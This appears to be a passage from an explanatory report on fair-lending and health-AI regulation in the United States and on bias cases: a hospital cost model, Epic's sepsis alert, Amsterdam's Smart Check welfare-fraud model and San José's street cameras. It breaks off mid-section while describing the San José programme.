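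Other parts of the rule affect people whom a test of approval rates would miss. Regulation B used to prohibit "acts or practices" that would discourage people from applying because of a protected characteristic, but it now covers only statements, including images. Lenders can use online advertising to choose who hears about a loan. The rule also bars commercial lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes for people who would otherwise struggle to borrow.

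A further rule, published on 1 May 2026, reduced the data that lenders must report on small business loans. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, they no longer have to report prices or the reasons for refusals. A regulator could have used those reasons to check whether lenders cited "length of credit history" much more often when refusing some groups than others.

### The lawsuits

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it largely unchanged, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. In May 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, asked the federal court in Washington, D.C. to cancel the rule (*National Fair Housing Alliance v. CFPB*).

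It argues that the rule contradicts ECOA, and it makes procedural claims that could succeed even if the court accepts the CFPB's reading of the statute. It says the agency allowed only 32 days for comments, answered them inadequately, relied on a flawed analysis of costs and benefits, and failed to convene a required panel on the effects on small businesses. It also disputes the acting director's authority to issue the rule. A win on procedure alone might not last, because the CFPB could repeat the process properly and adopt the same text.

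The Alliance didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, so the rule took effect as planned. In late October, Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reported another challenge. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups filed it on 29 October in federal court in Massachusetts. According to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, they object to the same three changes, on disparate impact, discouragement and special credit programmes. NCLC helps represent them, so it has a stake in the outcome.

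A borrower can bring a disparate-impact claim under ECOA even if neither group wins. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts interpret statutes for themselves and don't have to defer to an agency, so a borrower can ask a judge to reject the CFPB's interpretation. Cancelling the 2026 rule would restore the old regulation, but courts wouldn't have to agree with that either.

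### What other laws still require

Mortgage lenders have the least reason to stop testing. The Fair Housing Act covers loans to buy, improve or borrow against a home, and the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on the Act still applies. In January 2026 the federal housing department proposed repealing its own disparate-impact regulation, but a repeal wouldn't overturn the Court's reading of the statute.

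For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, legal protection against disparate impact depends largely on where the borrower lives. NCLC reports that every state except Mississippi has a credit discrimination statute, though not all of these statutes cover disparate impact. It lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. State courts don't have to follow the CFPB when they interpret their own statutes.

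States have also applied their laws to AI. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, a law firm's summary, cites New Jersey's disparate-impact rules and a Massachusetts settlement with a student lender over its AI models. A national lender could run separate models for different states, but testing one model everywhere would probably be cheaper. A lender that operates only in a state without such protections can more easily drop the tests for its car and personal loans, but it must still send every refused applicant an accurate notice.

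## What hospitals are told about clinical prediction models

A hospital that buys a prediction model, like a bank that buys a credit score, may know very little about how the model works. American hospitals use these models to warn of sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), predict who will be readmitted, and choose patients for extra care. In 2019 researchers showed that a widely used model for allocating extra care seriously underestimated how ill Black patients were.

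### A model that predicted cost

Hospitals and insurers used the model to pick people for care management programmes, which give patients with complex conditions more attention from specially trained staff. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, obtained the model's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital, and records of their illnesses and costs. The hospital automatically put forward anyone with a score in the top 3 percent.

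At that cutoff, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. The model predicted each patient's medical costs, on the assumption that ill people cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, largely because they had less access to care.

Suppose two patients have five chronic conditions each. One sees her specialists regularly and will cost $12,000 next year. The other can't easily get time off work and will cost $8,000. If the programme admits everyone whose forecast cost is above $10,000, it will admit only the first patient, even if the forecasts are perfectly accurate.

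The researchers then simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation assumes the hospital already knows who is ill, which a real model has to predict. When the researchers trained their own models, the Black share of the top group was 14 percent for a model that predicted cost and 27 percent for one that predicted chronic conditions. They also worked with the developer on data from 3.7 million insured patients, where a model that predicted a mixture of health and cost removed 84 percent of the excess illness among Black patients at a given score.

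### Which explanation would have exposed the fault

A decision explanation for the second patient would probably have listed her few appointments and low spending the previous year, and it would have been accurate. A doctor who knew her might have objected, but programme staff mainly look at the patients the model selects, and she wasn't one of them.

A mechanistic explanation of how the model turned a patient's records into a cost forecast would have added little, because the developer already knew that the model forecast cost. The usual fairness test would have been falsely reassuring, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. Removing race from the inputs would not have helped either, because the model never used it.

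Somebody could have spotted the problem by comparing two lines of the system documentation, one stating that the model predicted future cost and the other that its purpose was to find people who needed care. To measure the harm, the researchers also needed the hospital's own records of blood pressure, blood sugar and other signs of illness, broken down by race, which no developer's document would contain.

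### The label on predictive tools

A US rule known as HTI-1 put documentation of this kind inside the patient record system. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC, 2024) issued the rule as part of its programme for certifying record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to ONC's figures in the Federal Register (2025), 96 percent of hospitals had a certified system in 2021.

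The rule covers "predictive decision support interventions", which Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes as tools that learn relationships from training data and then produce a prediction, classification, recommendation or similar output. A reminder written by hand from a clinical guideline doesn't count. Since January 2025, a developer that supplies a predictive tool with its certified software has had to fill in 31 "source attributes", which together work as a model card. They cover who built and funded the tool, its purpose and known risks, its training data, how the developer tested it for accuracy and fairness, and how often the developer will update it. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users must get this information in plain language, on the screen itself or through a link.

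An honest card for the cost model might have included these entries:

| Source attribute | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Predicted health spending next year |
| Intended use | Finding patients who need extra care |
| Race as an input | Not used |
| Fairness in testing | Forecasts cost about equally well for Black and white patients |

The problem is visible in the first two entries but obscured in the last two. A hospital committee with an experienced doctor or health economist on it might well have asked why the model predicted spending, but a committee that checked only whether the fairness box had a good answer would have approved the model.

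There were other gaps in HTI-1. A developer could state that no information was available for some entries, including testing on outside data. If a hospital installed another company's model itself, its record system needed room for the 31 entries, but nobody had to fill them in. Developers also wrote the cards for their own products. The California Department of Justice (2026) mentions a Texas settlement with a healthcare AI company accused of making false claims to hospitals, and such a company could presumably make the same claims on a card.

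### The decision to remove it

On 26 October 2026 ONC released a final rule, HTI-5, that abolishes the source attributes for predictive tools. It also ends developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. That duty included monitoring whether a model's performance drifts over time (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Both requirements end on 28 December 2026.

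ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed only 14 after consultation. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, calls this a significant retreat, but ONC still removed the model cards. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the makers of record systems, was broadly pleased with the final rule.

In its proposal, ONC first argued that nobody read the cards. It wrote that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to read them, and that there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened one. It also argued that the expected benefits had not appeared, that rival technology companies outside the certification programme didn't have to produce cards, and that dropping the requirement would encourage innovation. ONC estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion,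 the present value of about $108 million a year in perpetuity. This figure includes savings from the other criteria that ONC removed, so it is not an estimate of how much the cards cost.

The argument about clinicians is probably correct, since a nurse responding to a sepsis alert at night won't read about training data. But *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), Nonalgorithmic's commentary on the rule, reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the change, and that some commenters pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that choose, buy and monitor software. ONC also proposed the repeal less than a year after the requirement took effect, which is early to expect published evidence of benefits.

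California's case rests partly on an inquiry that its attorney general began in 2022. Many hospitals told the California Department of Justice that they relied on vendors' assurances that a tool was unbiased and knew little about how vendors built their models. Some had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias, and the cost model shows why a check is needed. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90 percent of some 150 respondents considered transparency important. The survey shows that hospitals and others in the field want the information, but not that they use it, and coalition members are likely to want it more than most.

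ONC's complaint about unequal treatment has some merit. An electronic health records company that offers a sepsis model must provide a model card, but a start-up that sells a similar model directly to a hospital does not. California replies that nearly all hospitals use certified systems, so the standard still influences the whole market. That seems right, and hospitals can also point to the standard when they ask a start-up for the same information.

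The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) proposed keeping the attributes but making them machine-readable, with a new version for each update. A hospital's software could then automatically flag a changed training set, which would largely address the complaint that nobody has time to read the cards.

Hospitals can still demand the 31 entries in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large university hospital with its own AI committee can probably get them. A small rural hospital that buys whatever its electronic health record vendor offers has much less bargaining power and is also the least able to test a model itself.

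Hospitals will also have to do more of their own monitoring. Nonalgorithmic gives an example of what records can reveal, from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to authorise treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and after clinicians had reviewed the rest, the total was 84 percent:

(84 − 62) / (100 − 62) = 58 percent

The clinicians therefore approved 58 percent of the requests that the AI had not approved. Not all of these were necessarily errors by the AI, because a system can properly pass difficult cases to a human. But a hospital that doesn't record how often its staff override a model can't investigate whether those overrides reflect errors.

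### The discrimination rule that remains

ONC said that the safety of algorithms fell under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. That rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, and applies to hospitals that receive federal money, as nearly all do.

A 2024 version of the rule added duties for hospitals that use "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers AI as well as flowcharts and paper scoring sheets. A hospital may not discriminate through these tools. Since May 2025 it must also make reasonable efforts to identify which of them use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those that do.

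This works for a tool like the old formula for kidney function, which rated Black patients' kidneys as healthier than those of other patients with the same blood test result and so could delay their referral for a transplant. It would not have worked well for the cost model. A hospital might have listed the model because it used age and sex, but none of its inputs would have pointed to race. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital would first have to discover the disparity.

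The model card required by HTI-1 could help hospitals comply with the Section 1557 rule, because it had entries for the use of demographic data. The California Department of Justice argues that hospitals will find it much harder to comply without the card. Hospitals are responsible for complying, but they need the list of inputs from the developer, who will no longer have a federal duty to share it.

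In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the 2024 rule's extension of sex discrimination to gender identity, but for now hospitals must still look for race, age and the other characteristics in their decision tools. In November 2026 Nonalgorithmic still described the rule as the only federal floor for many tools. The executive order of April 2025 that told agencies to stop relying on disparate impact applies to health regulators as well as financial ones, so a federal case against a tool like the cost model, which nobody designed to disadvantage Black patients, looks unlikely.

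### What the FDA expects

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if it diagnoses disease or guides treatment, but a 2016 statute exempts some decision support. To be exempt, the software must advise a health professional, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its advice instead of relying mainly on the software. A developer may therefore avoid FDA review by showing doctors the reasons for a recommendation, even though a persuasive post-hoc explanation could make doctors trust a bad recommendation more.

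The statute also exempts administrative software. The California Department of Justice describes a model at the University of California, San Francisco, that predicted which patients would miss appointments so that staff could double-book their slots. Staff double-booked poorer and marginalised patients more often. If two patients turn up for one slot, somebody waits or gets a rushed appointment, even if the model's predictions are accurate. An FDA review of medical safety would be unlikely to cover such a tool.

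For AI that does count as a device, the FDA issued draft guidance in January 2025. It recommends that developers tell users that the device contains AI, what data it takes in, what it produces and how it fits into their work. Developers should also report how well the device performs, including for different groups of patients, and describe its known limits and possible biases. The draft recommends the model card format and includes a sample, though ONC proposed to drop model cards the same year.

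None of this requires a mechanistic explanation. In principles published in 2024, the FDA and the British and Canadian regulators ask for information about a device's logic only when it is available. Guidance is also not binding, though a company that needs the FDA's permission to sell a device has good reason to follow it.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The FDA's relaxed attitude to models' inner workings has a respectable defence. In a 2019 article, *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine has never required doctors to know why a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully understand how lithium stabilises mood. They use both because experience and trials show that patients benefit.

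London adds that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible mechanism is a poor substitute for evidence. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. When researchers later compared the drugs with a placebo in a trial, more patients died on the drugs. London concludes that regulators should require careful testing of a model for a specific task, and should not prefer a less accurate model merely because people can interpret it.

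The main reply is that a model tested in one place may not work in another. The California letter cites a well-known test of a sepsis model made by Epic, a large record company. Wong and colleagues (2021) ran it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported that the model would rank a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 76 to 83 percent of the time. In Michigan the figure was 63 percent, where 50 percent is a coin toss. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model raised an alert in 6,971:

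| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases that the model caught | 843 of 2,552 | 33 percent |
| Alerts that were correct | 843 of 6,971 | 12 percent |

Staff would have received about seven false alarms for every real case. Some of the gap between Michigan's results and Epic's own came from different definitions of sepsis rather than different patients. Epic overhauled the model in 2022.

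A model with the same error rates at two hospitals can also be less useful at the one where fewer patients are ill. Suppose it flags 80 percent of ill patients and 10 percent of the others. Among 1,000 patients of whom 200 are ill, it makes 160 correct alerts and 80 false ones. At a hospital where only 20 in 1,000 are ill, it makes 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, and nurses there will soon learn to ignore it.

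The Michigan researchers found the problem without looking inside the model, so London could answer that all this calls for more testing, not for explanations. But tests on past records miss some faults. In the 1990s, researchers building models to predict deaths from pneumonia noticed that one had learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. Asthma patients in their data did die less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, some asthma patients could have died. The researchers caught the fault because they could read the rule the model had learned.

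The comparison with aspirin is fairer for models that have been through similar trials. Drug trials measure whether patients who take the drug get better. Most tests of prediction models measure only whether the prediction came true, and the cost model would have passed such a test. A trial comparing patients' health with and without the model could have exposed the problem if the researchers had broken down the results by race. HTI-1 had an entry for studies of a tool's effect on outcomes, but this was one of the entries developers could mark as unavailable.

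Local testing has limits too. A small hospital with 2,000 admissions a year and the same sepsis rate as Michigan would have about 133 sepsis cases. If a tenth of them were from one ethnic minority, that would be about 13 cases. If the model caught half of these, its true detection rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. Such a hospital needs to pool its data with others or rely on the developer's figures, which is a good reason to require developers to publish them.

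### An assessment before the model exists

Developers choose what a model will predict before hospitals read its model card. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, designed an impact assessment for an earlier stage, when a company asks for data. It worked with the NHS AI Lab, a unit of England's health service, on a planned national platform of medical images. Companies would have to complete the assessment before they could use the images to build a product.

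The process has seven steps:

1. The company's team writes down the system's purpose, the people it may affect, and how it could harm or help them.
2. The platform's staff filter out incomplete or unsuitable applications.
3. The team presents its plans at a workshop with patients and members of the public.
4. The team revises its assessment in light of what it heard.
5. A data access committee considers the assessment and decides whether to release the images.
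6. The platform publishes the assessment.
7. The team revises it later, as the system changes.

The workshop is the most unusual part because patients discuss possible harms directly with the developers while the developers can still change the design. Someone who had put off seeing a doctor because of the expense might have spotted the flaw in the cost model immediately. The committee also has power over the company because it holds something the company needs. By contrast, Canada's peer reviewers can only make recommendations, and European supervisors receive a bank's assessment but don't have to approve it.

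*Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2022) lists several open questions, including who should take part, who should pay and how the discussion should feed back into the design. It also raises the option of adding an independent assessor, because there was no agreed way to judge the quality of an assessment.

There is little evidence of the process in use. The NHS AI Lab committed to a trial in 2022, but that doesn't show that any company changed its product or that the committee refused anyone data. The Ada Lovelace Institute itself recommended extensive trials before such assessments became standard practice or law.

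The committee also has power only over companies that need its data. A company that trains its model on scans from an American hospital group doesn't need the NHS platform, so it could skip the workshop and still sell the finished product to an NHS hospital.

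## Amsterdam's assessed and abandoned welfare fraud model

Amsterdam spent about four years developing and assessing a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate. In 2023 the city used it on real applicants for a few months, then dropped it because it still showed signs of bias and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors.

A national benefits scandal gave the city good reason to be careful. In 2013 the Dutch tax authority adopted a partly self-learning "risk classification model" to pick out parents likely to submit inaccurate claims for childcare benefits, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). It later emerged that officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Some families fell into poverty, and the Dutch government resigned in 2021. That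 year Utrecht University produced the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch) for public algorithms on behalf of the interior ministry, and Amsterdam helped to test it.

### What FRAIA asks

FRAIA is a long list of questions that lawyers, data specialists and managers answer together. Part 1 covers why the organisation wants an algorithm, Part 2 covers the data and the algorithm, and Part 3 covers how staff will use the output. Part 4 covers which fundamental rights the algorithm affects and how seriously, whether a less intrusive method would do, and whether the benefits justify the interference. The EU's FRIA has no question about less intrusive methods.

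*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on fifteen pilots from a round the government funded in 2023. The standard format was five hours of discussion with outside moderators. Participants liked hearing how colleagues in other roles had made their choices, and even the sceptics were positive afterwards. But participants often couldn't tell when they had answered a question well enough, because FRAIA has no standard for this. Five hours was enough to raise awareness of risks, but sometimes too little to examine the quality of the data or the algorithm's performance.

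Almost all the organisations brought an algorithm they had already built or were using, so they discussed Part 1, on why they wanted it, after deciding to use it. Straatman and colleagues also stress that FRAIA "does not test; it facilitates". A good result doesn't give an organisation permission to go ahead, though a bad one is a reason to change or stop the project.

The positive feedback should be discounted somewhat because the organisations were volunteers, the organisers struggled to find enough of them, and Utrecht University was helping to evaluate its own tool. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, later interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public sector. They found FRAIA helpful for identifying risks but lacking in specific guidance on how to test for and prevent bias (Weerts, 2026, *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*).

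### A model that people could read

Amsterdam's model was called Smart Check. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their joint account appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The Smart Check model would eventually have taken over the first check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of their applications. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

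The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, how many addresses they had on file and whether they had received benefits before. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that learns a separate effect for each input and adds the effects together. With invented numbers, and only three of the inputs, one applicant's total might be:

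−0.2 (starting value) + 0.4 (addresses) − 0.1 (earlier benefits) + 0.3 (assets) = 0.4

A standard formula turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

1 / (1 + e^−0.4) = 0.60

Smart Check flagged anyone who scored above 0.56, so this applicant would face an investigation. If her addresses had added nothing, she would have scored 0.50 and avoided it. As with the loan scorecard, this explanation is the model's actual calculation.

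The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, which were a weak basis. If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could have learned to repeat them. The city also admitted that its staff had used some subjective judgement in deciding which cases were "investigation-worthy", according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The files also covered only people already chosen for investigation. More than half of them counted as investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the wider population.

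### The first test and the choice of a measure

The city first ran Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

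Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers. They leaned the other way, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

"Wrongly flagged more often" can mean several things. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6 percent | 53.0 percent |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7 percent | 17.7 percent |
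| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6 percent | 33.3 percent |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9 percent | 43.9 percent |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the third measure. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

That choice is defensible but hides something. The figures imply that 53 percent of the Dutch applicants and 40 percent of the non-Dutch ones were not worth investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7 percent of each group, the city's measure would have shown perfect equality. But the mistakes in the non-Dutch group would have fallen on fewer people:

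13.7 / 53.0 = 26 percent

13.7 / 40.3 = 34 percent

An honest non-Dutch applicant would still have faced a noticeably higher risk of investigation than an honest Dutch one. The last measure in the table seems closer to what that applicant would care about. But equalising it would have widened other gaps, because an imperfect model can't equalise every measure when the groups differ in the share of people who deserve investigation. All four percentages would also be misleading if prejudice had affected who was judged to deserve investigation.

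### Reweighting the past

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't reduce the bias, so they changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the files contain 100 people with a non-Western nationality, of whom 60 were investigation-worthy, and 100 with a Western nationality, of whom 40 were. The team could multiply the cases by these weights:

| | Investigation-worthy | Not investigation-worthy |
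|---|---|---|
| Non-Western | 60 × 0.83 = 50 | 40 × 1.25 = 50 |
| Western | 40 × 1.25 = 50 | 60 × 0.83 = 50 |

In the weighted files, nationality no longer predicts who deserves investigation, so the model is less likely to penalise people for characteristics associated with nationality.

The correction worked on the test data. Western and non-Western applicants were now almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and internal tests suggested the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the team corrected only for nationality. The gap between men and women remained, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

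Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, objected that equal results for migrants overall could conceal unfairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain districts. Weerts makes the more basic objection that reweighting treats all gaps alike, although a gap can come from poor data, biased labels or real inequality, and each cause needs a different remedy. If past investigators were prejudiced, for example, nobody knows which of the 60 cases they got wrong, so giving all 60 less weight may not help the right people. None of the 14 professionals Weerts interviewed used this kind of technique.

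In spring 2023 the city listed Smart Check in a public register of government algorithms. The Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, records a data protection assessment, an AI impact assessment, a FRAIA and an ethics guide. In it, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it assessed applications better than staff did.

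### The live pilot

The model then scored nearly 1,600 real applications. The city's register gives the dates as April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports puts the pilot between June and August. The measured bias had changed direction:

| Stage | Who was more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals, women |
| First model, test | Non-Dutch and non-Western nationals, men |
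| Reweighted model, test | Men and parents; almost no gap by nationality |
| Reweighted model, live | Dutch nationals, women, parents |

The model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city had built it to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, but it flagged more. It was about as likely as caseworkers to pick an application that deserved investigation.

The city could have predicted the extra investigations. Suppose half the training cases deserved investigation, 7 percent of new applications did, and the two sets were otherwise alike. In the training files, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44 that the case deserves investigation. Among new applicants, the odds are much lower:

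(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) = 0.096

That is a probability of about 9 percent, so investigators would investigate roughly eleven people with this score to find one whose application warranted it. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the cutoff was too low and would have been easy to raise.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The correction may have been too strong for new applicants, who differed from the people caseworkers had chosen to investigate in the past. Staff also decided which flags were wrong, and they may have judged differently once real investigations followed. Some of the change could be due to chance. If half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11 percent of women and 9 percent of men, women would be wrongly flagged 22 percent more often, but the difference would be only about 1.3 standard errors. The same 22 percent gap would be less likely to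 be due to chance if the error rates were higher.

It isn't clear how well the city could compare the model with its caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' check, which left the city with no comparison from the same period. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city knew its model was biased in the pilot but not whether caseworkers would have done better with the same 1,600 people.

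The project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

### An objection that fairness could not answer

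The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, first heard about Smart Check in autumn 2021. Its advice led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022, after three meetings and more than a year before the pilot, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that using the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

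This objection would apply even to a model with no bias. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 300 of them are committing fraud. A very good model catches 80 percent of the fraud and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest applicants, whatever their sex or nationality:

0.80 × 300 = 240 correct flags

0.05 × 9,700 = 485 wrong flags

The model passes the fairness test, but it has profiled all 10,000 applicants, and two thirds of the people it flags are honest. Better data or new weights could reduce the number of wrong flags, but the city would still have to decide whether it should profile everyone who asks for help in order to find 240 people.

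The city could partly answer this criticism because Smart Check looked for serious errors as well as fraud. The 3 percent figure therefore understates what it could find, and catching an error early can save someone from repaying money later. Caseworkers also already checked every application, so applicants would still face suspicion if the project ended. But the council's members had called those existing checks discriminatory too. They wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the burden of reporting every change in circumstances, and its distrust of recipients.

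Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to agree. But officials may misjudge how recipients feel about such systems. A study that uses Smart Check as an example, summarised in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, found that people who don't receive benefits consistently overestimate how much recipients trust AI. A hypothetical right of appeal increased that trust only slightly.

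In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council. It said an evaluation had found that the arrangement wasn't working properly, and it planned to consult organisations that represent recipients until it had a replacement (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Former members can't join the new advisory council under its rules (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), so the people who knew most about the Smart Check case can't advise on the next one from inside the council. Neither document connects these changes to Smart Check.

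### Whether the process worked

One can see this as a success. The childcare scandal went on for years, while Amsterdam measured the harm in a small pilot and stopped within months. It tested its own caseworkers, gave journalists the code and published its reasoning. The pilot served its purpose by revealing problems that nobody could find on paper.

The assessments did not stop the project. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved it. It ended because of the results of the live pilot and because a politician would have had to defend them. Another politician might have granted the extra 12 months. The city's own accounts differ on what was decisive. Its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the pilot's results as positive on the chosen measures and attributes the end of the project to the city council's concerns.

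The order of events also supports the critics. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 and consulted welfare recipients two years later. It told the elected city council in March 2023, the month it planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. This was a bad time to ask whether to build the system, because the city already had a working model, had spent most of the budget and had a team that believed in the project.

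The city could have compared Smart Check with clearer application forms or better training for caseworkers before it wrote any code. Weerts explains that under European discrimination law, an organisation whose neutral rule disadvantages a protected group must show that the rule is suitable, necessary and proportionate. If a reasonable alternative discriminates less, the organisation has to use it, even if it costs slightly more or works slightly less well, and the alternative doesn't have to be an algorithm.

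The city could also have first re-examined a random sample of applications, without consequences for the applicants, as it later did with the ones the model flagged. If the council's figure was right, about 30 in a sample of 1,000 would have been fraudulent. That is too few to train a model on, but the sample would have given the city a realistic basis for setting its cutoff and discussing proportionality. It might not have revealed the later reversal of the bias.

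So the pilot worked, but the assessments before it failed to help the city decide whether it should build the model, which was their purpose. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview with her university's magazine, Cursor, Weerts says that a careful organisation should be able to get some such systems right. But she adds that this may cost so much that preventing fraud in the first place would be a better use of the money.

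After abandoning the model, the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare checks but has postponed it several times.

### How far a readable model helped

Because the model was interpretable, staff could see which facts had led to a flag, and the journalists could invent an applicant and follow her score. An applicant could challenge a particular fact, such as an address where she had never lived. Interpretability also helps with the legal test, because the city has to defend each criterion as relevant and can hardly do so if nobody can identify the criteria.

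But nobody could have found the bias by reading the model. Having several addresses has the same effect for everyone. It disadvantages a group only if its members tend to have more addresses, and the model doesn't contain that information. Doctors could see that the pneumonia model was wrong about asthma because they knew that asthma is dangerous, but nobody at the city had comparable knowledge of how many addresses an honest welfare applicant should have.

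To measure the bias, the journalists needed to know what had happened to real applicants in each group, but data protection law prevented the city from giving them the records. They sent their tests to the city instead, and its staff ran them on the real data and returned only totals for groups such as women, parents and people under 30. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first arrangement of its kind, as far as the newsroom knows. The journalists had to trust the city, which could have sent false numbers. They saw no sign that it had, but the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

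A resident would learn much less from the public register. Its entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still contains the claims that it treats groups more equally and judges applications better than staff. The entry omits what happened in the pilot.

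## San José's street cameras and the harms residents foresaw

Amsterdam began consulting welfare recipients two years after it started designing its model. San José, a Californian city of nearly a million people, consulted residents about its AI street cameras while still testing them. Many residents feared that the city would use the cameras to punish people who lived in their vehicles. The city later dropped that use, but the people who ran the assessment mostly credit a newspaper article for the decision.

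### A car that looked for people's homes

In July 2023 the city council told staff to find out whether object detection, software that recognises things in images, could help enforce the city's 72-hour parking limit. From December, a city-owned Toyota with about six cameras made trips through District 10, in the south of the city, and four companies ran the footage through their software. The city's planning form, *Detecting Road Issues and Debris in San José*, lists six targets: rubbish, graffiti, potholes, parking violations, tent encampments, and lived-in vehicles, including motorhomes (RVs).

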